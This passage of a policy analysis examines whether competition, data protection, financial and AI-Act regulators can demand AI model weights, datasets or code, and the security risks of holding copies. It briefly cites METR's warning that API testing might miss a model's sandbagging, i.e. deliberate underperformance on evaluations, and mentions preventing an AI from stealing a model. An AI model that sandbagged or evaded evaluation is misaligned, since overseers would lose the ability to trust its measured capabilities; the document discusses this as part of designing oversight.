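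When a case moves to another authority, the evidence can move with it. According to the Rome judgment, other national authorities sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, and the Garante sent material on the infringements it considered ongoing. These files held correspondence and documents, but if an authority had copied a model or a dataset, the change of jurisdiction could have produced a second copy in another country without anyone reassessing whether that was safe.

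Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many of the world's largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train Grok. The DPC told the court that X had refused its requests to stop using the posts and to delay the next version of Grok, according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*. X then agreed to suspend its use of posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The DPC ended the case in September after X made the commitment permanent (Data Protection Commission, 2024). X also undertook to delete the data it had gathered for Grok in those months, according to The Journal, but deleting posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

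In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another, about sexualised images of real people that Grok had apparently produced. The Commission has not announced that it took a copy of Grok or its training data in either inquiry. To judge whether X had a legal basis for using the posts, it mainly needs to know which posts X used, when, and what X told the people who wrote them. In the inquiry about images, investigators may want to test whether Grok still produces them, but they can do that through the ordinary interface.

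The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of its AI work without using these powers. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a "voluntary, engagement-driven model" in which officials discuss products with companies before launch. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. This approach stops the data from entering a model and creates no new copies. But the DPC has to trust the companies to keep their word or find a way to check, and the statement does not explain how it will check.

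Data protection authorities sometimes take large quantities of data. In 2018 the ICO searched the London offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to profile voters. The ICO later reported that its investigation had covered about 700 terabytes.

### Trade secrets go to the authority

Companies often resist explaining their algorithms by claiming they are trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this objection in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet would not fully explain.

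The court held that the customer had a right to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied, and that a complicated formula would not count as one. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically rule out disclosure whenever a trade secret is involved.

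The ruling protects a company's secrets from its customers by having the secrets sent to officials instead. VinciWorks' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act coming into force* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Britain, where a court can inspect the withheld material first in disputes over people's requests for their own data. A developer is therefore unlikely to succeed by arguing that a secret is too valuable for the authority to see, and would do better to negotiate how the authority sees it.

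The EU Court of Justice's judgment in C-203/22 is a weak basis for demanding weights, because it concerns a person's right to an explanation, not the investigative powers in Article 58 of the GDPR. The court held that a complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and a model's weights would be even harder to understand. A written account of which facts about the customer affected the result, supported by tests that change one fact at a time, would be more useful than the weights and less dangerous to store.

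### Ordering a company to destroy a model

Authorities can also order a company to delete a model, which reduces the number of copies. The FTC has done this in several consumer protection cases. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures, after accusing the company of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete the system's images and any models derived from them.

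The FTC did not need to possess any of these models to order their destruction. For Everalbum and Kurbo, it had to establish how the companies obtained the data and that they had built something with it. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists the measures European authorities might take over unlawful training, which include erasing all or part of a dataset and ordering the developer to retrain the model. The opinion also allows for ordering the erasure of the model itself, as the FTC did, which would be easier to justify for a face recognition tool than for an expensive general-purpose model that drew only a tiny part of its training data from the unlawful source.

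An authority that orders a company to delete a model has to find out whether the company did so. A copy of the model would be little help, because it would show what the company once had but not whether the company kept another copy. The FTC required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This deters lying, but it would not reveal a backup that an honest company had forgotten.

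An authority could ask for more than a sworn statement without holding the weights. Before the deletion, the company could list every version of the model, including backups and the copies it saved during training, with a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and it reveals nothing useful about the weights. Inspectors could check the list against the company's storage records, watch the deletion, and return later to search for files with the same hashes. A dishonest company could defeat that search by changing a single number in a file, which changes its hash, so inspectors would also need to look for unexplained files of about the right size and question the engineers separately.

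Retraining is harder to verify, because the company still has a model and the authority has to know what data it was trained on. Inspectors can search the new training dataset on the company's premises for the records it was supposed to remove, and compare the dataset with the logs of the training run. They can also prompt the new model for information about the people concerned. If it outputs their data, something has probably gone wrong, but if it does not, that proves little. The EDPB cautions that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that statistical tests for whether a record was in the training data cannot prove that it was, because testers have no sound way to estimate how often the tests give false positives.

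Deletion also has to cover copies held outside the company. The FTC required Rite Aid to tell third parties that had received its images or models to delete them. This works only if the company knows who the recipients are and can persuade or compel them to comply. A regulator that took a copy during the investigation would also be a recipient.

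## Financial regulators

Competition and data protection authorities have mostly relied on documents, tests and written answers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. In 2015 it proposed to go further than those authorities and open trading firms' source code to inspection without a subpoena, but it abandoned the plan in 2020. The dispute over the plan is the closest precedent for one over model weights, because trading code, like weights, would give a rival who copied it the benefit of years of work, and the firm could not make it secret again.

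### Regulation AT

According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), automated systems took part in over 60 per cent of futures volume in roughly the two years to October 2014. Such systems can fail quickly. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because a technician had not installed new code on one of its eight servers, and a disused function on that server began sending orders.

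Most of the proposal, known as Regulation AT, concerned safety measures such as limits on order size. But it would also have required each firm to keep a "source code repository" with a record of every material change and the reason for it. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, explained that an existing record-keeping rule would have opened the repository to any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice. At the time, the CFTC needed a subpoena to compel a firm to hand over its code. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) notes that firms could often negotiate the conditions under which the agency received and held the code. The proposal would have taken away most of their bargaining power.

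J. Christopher Giancarlo, one of the three commissioners then in office, objected to the repository in a statement attached to the proposal. He wrote that a firm's code, unlike ordinary records of what it has bought, shows what it will buy or sell when particular events occur. He doubted that the government could keep such files safe and warned that a theft could ruin firms and disrupt the markets. His warning is plausible because a thief who knew how a large trader's software reacts could trade ahead of it or provoke it into selling.

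In November 2016 the CFTC's commissioners voted two to one to seek public comment on a revised procedure, according to the futures industry's trade association (FIA, 2016). Staff would now need a majority vote of the commissioners. They could then obtain code through a "special call", an administrative demand that the agency already used for other trading records.

Giancarlo cast the dissenting vote. In his *Statement of Dissent* (2016), he argued that a vote inside the agency did not help the owner of the code. A firm that receives a subpoena can dispute its scope, timing and manner, if necessary before a federal judge, but the special call gave it no such opportunity. The revised rule would not have stopped the staff who supervise markets from passing the code to colleagues who prosecute firms, who would then not have needed a subpoena.

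The CFTC's majority wanted code for routine oversight, including after market disruptions in which nobody was suspected of wrongdoing. That aim was reasonable, and a subpoena is an awkward way to approach an innocent firm. But Giancarlo pointed out that a subpoena also required only a commission vote, so the special call would not have been faster. The CFTC could have kept the special call for routine oversight and added a right to contest it.

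On security, the revision cited confidentiality laws that already bound the CFTC. Giancarlo, who listed recent breaches at other financial regulators, wanted practical safeguards written into the rule. He suggested that staff could read the code at the firm's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and return it when they finished. Either method would have let the CFTC read all the code it wanted. An inspector needs little more than a screen and a desk to read code at a firm's premises, but examining a frontier model there would also require the developer's computers and probably some of its engineers.

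Giancarlo also predicted that regulators around the world would copy the CFTC and demand the code behind search engines, phones and driverless cars. This argument was weaker, because other governments did not need the CFTC's example. The EU gave the Commission access to gatekeepers' algorithms in 2022, two years after the CFTC had given up.

A less prominent objection to the revision applies directly to AI. Many trading firms rent their software, and the revision would have made them responsible for producing their suppliers' code, which the suppliers had already said they would refuse to provide. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI would be in the same position if a supervisor ordered it to produce the weights. It could hand over its contract, its prompts and its own tests, but not the weights, because it has never had them.

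### The withdrawal and the bill in Congress

Regulation AT made no further progress after Giancarlo became the CFTC's chairman in 2017. The agency had received more than 160 comments, most of them hostile, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*. A common fear was that competitors might obtain a copy of the code from the regulator's database. On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal, as FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reported. The two Democrats, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, voted against. The official notice, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), specifically rejected compelling firms to produce source code without a subpoena.

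In December 2020 the CFTC adopted a much shorter rule, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which places the duties on exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading, run every electronic order through risk controls before it can trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The rule has no source code requirement, and an exchange can block an order that is a thousand times too large without knowing why a trader's software sent it.

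The trading firms kept the protection of the subpoena process, but the CFTC can still subpoena source code, and a future commission could propose something like Regulation AT again. The firms' main complaint was about procedure, so citing the episode would help an AI company less against a subpoena for model weights, which it could challenge in court, than against a demand made without a subpoena.

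Some members of Congress wanted to write the subpoena requirement into law for another agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American stock markets. Representative Sean Duffy introduced the Protection of Source Code Act in October 2017. SEC examiners routinely visit firms and can ask for records without a subpoena. Proskauer's *US House Bill Aims to Curtail SEC Staff's Ability* explains that the bill would have barred these examiners, and investigators who had not yet obtained authority to issue subpoenas, from compelling a firm to give them its code.

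The *Protection of Source Code Act* (2018) covered "algorithmic trading source code or similar intellectual property". A firm that trades with a neural network could have argued that the network's weights were similar intellectual property, since they determine its trades as written rules do in an older program. The bill would not have helped most AI developers, because it restricted only the SEC.

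Trading firms supported the Protection of Source Code Act in a letter that mentioned "cyber-breach and misappropriation", reprinted in Markets Media's *Firms Join Support Protection Source Code Act* (2017). Opponents quoted in Financial Advisor's *House Approves Bill That Makes It Harder For SEC* replied that the SEC must be able to reconstruct algorithmic trading accurately and efficiently. They had a point, though investigators can usually establish what a program did from order records and are more likely to need the code to find out why.

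In February 2018 the House of Representatives passed the measure 271 to 145, as part of a larger package. Bloomberg's *House Votes to Require SEC Subpoena for Traders' Source Code* reported that the Senate had not scheduled a vote. Senator David Perdue introduced a Senate version that December, but the Congress ended a few weeks later without enacting it.

A criminal case from the same period shows that investigators can prove what a program was for without routine access to code. In 2015 a jury in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Prosecutors had records of the orders, and the programmer who built his software testified that Coscia had wanted it to act like a decoy.

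### What European supervisors ask for

European supervisors make lighter routine demands, although their legal powers are in some ways broader. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act, in force since May 2013, allowed supervisors to require a description of a firm's trading algorithms, their parameters or limits, the main risk controls and details of the firm's tests. It also required traders to label orders generated by an algorithm.

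The EU adopted almost the same list in Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on investment markets, which has applied since January 2018. A national supervisor can request this information regularly or whenever it wants, and can ask for "further information" about a firm's algorithmic trading and the systems used for it.

In Article 17, the trading parameters or limits "to which the system is subject" are restrictions placed on the software, such as a maximum order size. They do not include a model's weights, which AI researchers also call parameters. The weights are part of the system itself, so a supervisor who wanted them would have to rely on the request for further information or on another article.

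Article 69 would be the stronger basis. It requires member states to let supervisors see and copy any document "or other data in any form" that could be relevant to their work. A supervisor could plausibly use this power to obtain source code, and even the weights of a bank's own trading model. European firms therefore have less formal protection than the American firms that defeated Regulation AT. Their protection is that the law's ordinary procedure starts with a description, so a supervisor has to decide that the description is inadequate before asking for more.

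The technical standards in Delegated Regulation 2017/589 determine what records firms keep. A firm must test an algorithm before using it, assess its own systems every year, and record each material change to its software, including who made it, who approved it and when. After a failure like Knight Capital's, these records would help a supervisor find out what had changed and who had checked it, which might take weeks to work out from the code.

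Supervisors also receive reports of completed trades that identify the algorithm responsible. If a price jumps suspiciously, a supervisor can trace the trades to an algorithm and ask how the algorithm works and how the firm tested it. Britain has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to keep an inventory of their trading algorithms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, reviewed several trading firms' controls in 2025. It relied largely on the firms' annual self-assessments and found that some lacked detail.

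A firm writes the description of its own trading algorithm and can leave out anything embarrassing. This matters less in trading than it would in AI, because exchanges independently record every order and a supervisor can compare those records with the firm's description. Nobody outside an AI developer keeps a comparable record of its model's answers, so a regulator that applied the European approach to AI would need its own evidence, such as tests that its staff design and watch.

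### Skilled person reviews

Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, can also use section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", typically an accountant, lawyer or technical consultant. The regulator sets the questions. It either approves an expert for the firm to hire or appoints one itself and charges the firm.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer complaints about mortgages, and the FCA suspects that the model treats some customers unfairly. A skilled person could work inside the bank, run several thousand test complaints through the model and compare its answers with the bank's real decisions. The FCA would receive error rates, examples and recommendations without having to store the customers' files or the model. The ICO's new power to commission reports works similarly.

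The expert still has to see the material, so the review moves part of the security problem from the regulator to a consulting firm. The problem is small if the expert works on the bank's equipment and takes away only notes. The expert's report can also leak. In 2017 the BBC obtained a confidential skilled person report on the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling businesses, and a parliamentary committee published it in full the following year. An expert who finds a way around a model's safeguards should put the instructions for reproducing it in a separate, restricted annex or leave them with the bank.

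A skilled person review of a firm can also require help from the AI developer that supplies it. Under section 166, anyone who provides the firm with services related to the subject of the review must give the expert whatever help they reasonably require, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce this. If the mortgage bank rents its model, the expert could ask the developer for test results, the dates of updates or an explanation of a strange answer. A request for the weights would be much harder to justify as reasonable, since the expert can test the model through the bank's account.

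### Reaching developers through the banks

Financial firms increasingly depend on AI they did not build. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm. If several large banks rent the same model and it fails, they are all affected at once. Supervisors can use this dependence to reach a developer that is not a financial firm.

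The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, provides two routes, the first of which is through contracts. Under Article 30, a bank that relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function must secure rights of access, inspection and audit for itself and its supervisor. The supervisor must also be able to copy relevant documentation on site if it is critical to the supplier's operations. An AI developer that sells directly to banks for these functions may already have agreed to such terms. However, a weights file may not count as "documentation", and Article 30 lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers.

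The other route is direct oversight of suppliers that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities have designated as critical. The authorities consider how important a supplier is to the financial system, whether firms use it for essential activities and whether they could replace it. One authority then acts as lead overseer. It can request information, examine records and data "irrespective of the medium", take copies and inspect the supplier's premises. An inspection can cover any system, device or data that contributes to the service the supplier sells to financial firms. A model that answers a bank's questions contributes to that service, so the inspection power, read literally, covers its weights.

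If a supplier does not cooperate, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, which is €100 million a day, would face a penalty of up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. That is far below the maximum fine under the GDPR, and a frontier developer might decide that its weights are worth more than the penalty.

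DORA's purpose supports a narrower reading than its literal text, because the overseer has to judge whether a supplier can keep its service running and secure. For an AI developer, the overseer would want to know whether a backup data centre can take over, how the company warns banks before it changes a model, and who can reach the servers. An inspector can answer these questions by watching a recovery exercise and reading access logs. The inspector can also legitimately examine the security of the weights, but can check how the company stores them without opening or copying them.

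As of early December 2026, no specialist AI developer was under direct oversight in the EU. The authorities designated 19 suppliers for this oversight in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups them into large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and makers of financial technology. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list.

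At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, though the officials gave no timetable. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes that a supplier can volunteer for designation. A developer might welcome designation because it could reassure banks.

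Britain has a similar system for "critical third parties", in which the Treasury designates suppliers and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them. The regulators can gather information from a designated supplier and commission a skilled person to report on it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the European or British arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

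Several of these companies train AI models, but none of them is on the lists for that reason. Google develops Gemini, Microsoft and Amazon have their own models, and Bloomberg announced a 50-billion-parameter model for finance in 2023. British oversight covers only the particular services on which the financial system depends and, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, only the resilience of those services. The regulators could ask how Google Cloud would restore a bank's access to Gemini after a failure, but they would struggle to justify a request for Gemini's weights on resilience grounds.

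The cloud companies also hold other developers' models. Amazon Web Services, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude, so an inspection of its data centres could bring officials close to Claude's weights even though no financial regulator has designated Anthropic. The inspection terms should exclude customers' files and models unless the owner has been told and had a chance to object.

Even if the EU authorities designated Anthropic or OpenAI, their power to inspect premises outside the EU would be limited. Financial firms in the EU can keep using a designated supplier from elsewhere only if it has an EU subsidiary, but the subsidiary need not hold the weights. The lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country's authorities do not object. If a developer kept its weights in an American data centre, either the developer or the US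 government could therefore block an inspection there.

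## AI laws that name models, code or training data

Legislators wrote most competition, privacy and financial laws with other material in mind, so an authority that wants model weights has to argue that they count as records, personal data or equipment. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers directly to models, training data and source code. A European Commission regulation adopted under the Act in July 2026 adds model weights.

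The Act has separate rules for models and systems. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, can perform many kinds of task, and AI systems, such as ChatGPT, are products that run on models. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU, and national authorities supervise most systems.

### Documents, dialogue and evaluation

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the technical documentation that the Act already requires, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the developer trained it, and where the training data came from. Weights are arguably information too, but the Act covers access to the model in a separate article with its own conditions. A developer could therefore challenge a request for weights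 under Article 91.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of member state representatives. The Office may do this to check compliance if the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific advisers. The Commission can request access through an API (an interface that lets programs send prompts to a model and receive its answers) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

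CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, argued that access to a model should always be a last resort. The Act supports this for compliance checks, because the AI Office must first find the documents insufficient. That condition doesn't apply to investigations of systemic risks, so the Office could start with the model, though it would still have to explain its purpose and reasons.

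The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. BSA (2026), which represents software companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to make the dialogue compulsory, but the final regulation leaves it optional. A developer that expects a demand should ask for a dialogue, because it is the best opportunity to propose a safer form of access before the Commission commits to another.

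### Access to weights under the 2026 regulation

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 specifies what "further appropriate technical means" can include. Article 2 lists internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone interacts with it. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation does not limit access to those levels.

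Each Commission decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission cannot automatically demand everything on the list. The Digital Markets Act requires less precision.

The regulation does not define "system state". The term could mean the hidden instructions a chatbot receives, or the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. BSA wanted to delete "modify" because it feared officials might alter a live model. Officials have legitimate reasons to modify the state, such as removing signs that a conversation is a test to see whether the answers change. They could do this on a separate instance in the developer's data centre without affecting the public service.

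Developers must also remove constraints that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A low limit on prompts per hour would probably qualify. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) asked the Commission to state explicitly that it could test a model both with and without its safeguards. The final text does not say this, but the Commission has a good argument for testing both versions, based on the rule on constraints and the reference to employees' access.

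Article 2 grants access to weights without requiring the developer to deliver a copy, so officials could work on the developer's machines. The comparison with employees partly helps the developer, since a company with good security lets very few employees export weights. However, "all levels" includes the administrators who can export them.

Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supported including weights because tests through an API can miss important risks. In 2025 METR, which tests AI models, warned that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 might not detect "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Uuk concludes that detecting it would have required access to the model's internal reasoning. That is a good argument against relying on API tests, but a developer can show evaluators a model's reasoning without giving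 them its weights.

BSA argued that anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain and repurpose it, which goes far beyond what an assessment requires. It suggested controlled API access, joint tests or a secure environment in which the developer keeps custody. The adopted regulation permits all of these, so BSA's objection applies mainly to handing over a copy of the weights. BSA also warned, as Giancarlo had about trading code, that countries with weaker security would make the same demand.

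The Commission may also require a developer to stop logging the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation, even though those logs could help trace a leak.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, but it must first assess whether they have information security protocols or "access to" some. CCIA Europe had asked for a mandatory standard that the Commission would verify, and for a rule against one expert evaluating several competitors. The final text contains neither, though the Commission must consider an expert's previous appointments. Developers can object to an expert in writing. The clause on dismissing an expert after an objection mistakenly refers to paragraph 4 of Article 3, while the right to object is in paragraph 5.

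### Transfer, storage and deletion

Article 14 of the regulation requires "documents or any other information" to be sent to the Commission digitally, and Article 7 applies this rule to source code that a developer submits in its defence. Neither article mentions weights, but "any other information" is broad enough to include them if the Commission ever required a copy.

The transmission rules would protect such a copy poorly. Documents need a qualified electronic signature, which shows who signed a file but does not keep its contents secret. Article 14 does not require encryption, although the Commission may issue technical specifications. If digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the sender may use registered mail or, if that also fails, deliver the documents by hand. The drafters evidently had correspondence and evidence in mind. A developer facing a demand for weights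 should ask the Commission to specify, in the "conditions" in its decision, where the weights stay, who can access them and when any copy must be destroyed.

The developer has stronger arguments under the AI Act itself. Article 78 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) binds the Commission and national authorities to duties of confidentiality. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. If officials can run every planned test in the developer's data centre, a copy is hard to justify as strictly necessary.

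Article 78 requires adequate cybersecurity measures but does not specify what they are. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation ignored this duty and proposed a provision modelled on the GDPR's security rules. The final version extends the duties of necessity, security and deletion to outside experts, but adds no technical standard for the Commission's own systems. Like the GDPR's security standard, Article 78's is general, so the parties would need to agree on a specific level of protection before anyone copied weights.

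Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The 2026 regulation may require the Commission to show its file to an accused developer's outside lawyers and experts. A decision that grants access to weights could exclude the weights from both kinds of sharing.

### Training data and source code of high-risk systems

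Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, national authorities can obtain "full access" to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets behind a high-risk AI system, as far as their work requires it. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Developers use validation data to adjust a model during training and testing data to measure how well the finished system works. Where appropriate, authorities can use remote access with security safeguards, which lets them query a dataset without receiving it.

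The conditions for source code are stricter. The authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted tests based on the company's data and documentation or found them insufficient. Weights would probably not count as source code, because they come from training rather than from a programmer. An authority could still argue that they are part of the system's technical documentation, but the drafters are unlikely to have set strict conditions for code while letting authorities demand the whole trained model as documentation.

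These powers will matter more once the duties for high-risk systems apply. A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, an authority will struggle to argue that it needs source code to check requirements that do not yet apply.

Many high-risk systems will run on rented models. A recruitment company that ranks job applicants with a model from Google, for example, cannot hand over the model's weights or training data. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, an authority that cannot finish its investigation can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

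The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Office can inspect these companies' premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, seal rooms and "take or obtain in any form copies" of data and records. ChatGPT's weights are data, so an official could argue that an inspection team may copy them. This is a clearer basis for copying weights than the 2026 regulation, which names weights but does not mention copying them.

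A developer could object on three grounds. The inspection power is for investigating the system, while Article 92 has a separate procedure for examining the model. Article 78 still limits officials to what is strictly necessary. The inspection power also covers only the company's own business premises in the EU, so it would not extend to an American data centre. Inspectors could still connect to weights there from an employee's computer, so the company should decide in advance what its European staff can access.

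### Fines and other penalties

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the company breaks the Act's main rules, ignores a request for documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model. The Commission has to show intent or negligence, and the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

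*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for withholding documents or access. Article 101 contains no such tier. The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), which covers false or misleading answers about AI systems, so a lawyer who relied on them would underestimate by two-thirds the maximum fine for refusing access to a model.

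For a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for every day a company refuses to comply. Uuk noticed that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set an amount or a procedure for these payments, and the final regulation does not either.

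A developer might therefore decide to pay a single fine rather than expose its most valuable model. The Commission has a stronger sanction. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Refusing access may make it harder for the developer to show that the risk is small. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly mentioned these powers on 11 September 2026 when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

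### Claude Mythos and the first requests

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model, though it had no legal power to demand access. The European Commission also wanted access but could only negotiate, because its enforcement powers over the most advanced models did not apply until 2 August (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while the Commission had not yet reached an agreement in its talks with Anthropic.

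The dispute appears to have been about using and testing Mythos, and the Commission did not publicly ask for its weights. If the Commission's powers had already applied, Anthropic could also have disputed its authority over Mythos. The AI Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer that offers a model only to chosen partners elsewhere could argue that the Act does not apply. This remains a practical problem, as Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

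The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions. The Commission did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer journalists who asked whether they were among the recipients.

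Some developers of the most advanced AI models had to explain their cybersecurity and the physical protection of their infrastructure to the European Commission, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen wanted to know how they would prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access the companies gave outside evaluators, how they responded to the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

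None of this requires a copy of a model, but the answers could still help a thief. A complete reply about protection against theft would describe where a developer keeps its weights, who can access them and which weaknesses it has not yet fixed. If several leading developers answered fully, the Commission would hold such a description for each of them. The companies could reduce the risk by giving a general account in writing and showing officials the sensitive details in person.

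The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under some other EU laws, and under the AI Act's own rules for systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with "a request". Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for silence, but a developer should still treat the first as binding.

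As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have followed these requests with a decision demanding access to a model. It would not have to publish such a decision, so outsiders may learn of the first one only if the developer challenges it in court or someone leaks it.

### American law and White House practice

Congress has passed no law that names model weights among the things an agency can demand. California has two related laws. One, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and the other requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Both require only descriptions, so complying with them creates no new copy of a model or dataset.

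The federal government has nevertheless started to review frontier models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration, whose officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, changed sharply after Mythos was announced. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a proposed law requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

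No licensing law sets the terms of these reviews, so their security depends on what each developer negotiates. A company that needs a quick answer before a launch has little leverage to refuse a particular form of access. External auditors could also end up holding the weights, but the developer hires them and can use the contract to keep the weights on its own machines, as a bank in Britain can with a skilled person.

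The government has also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the government require reports and inspect records, premises and property. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, who owned and held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. The order did not require them to hand over the weights. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

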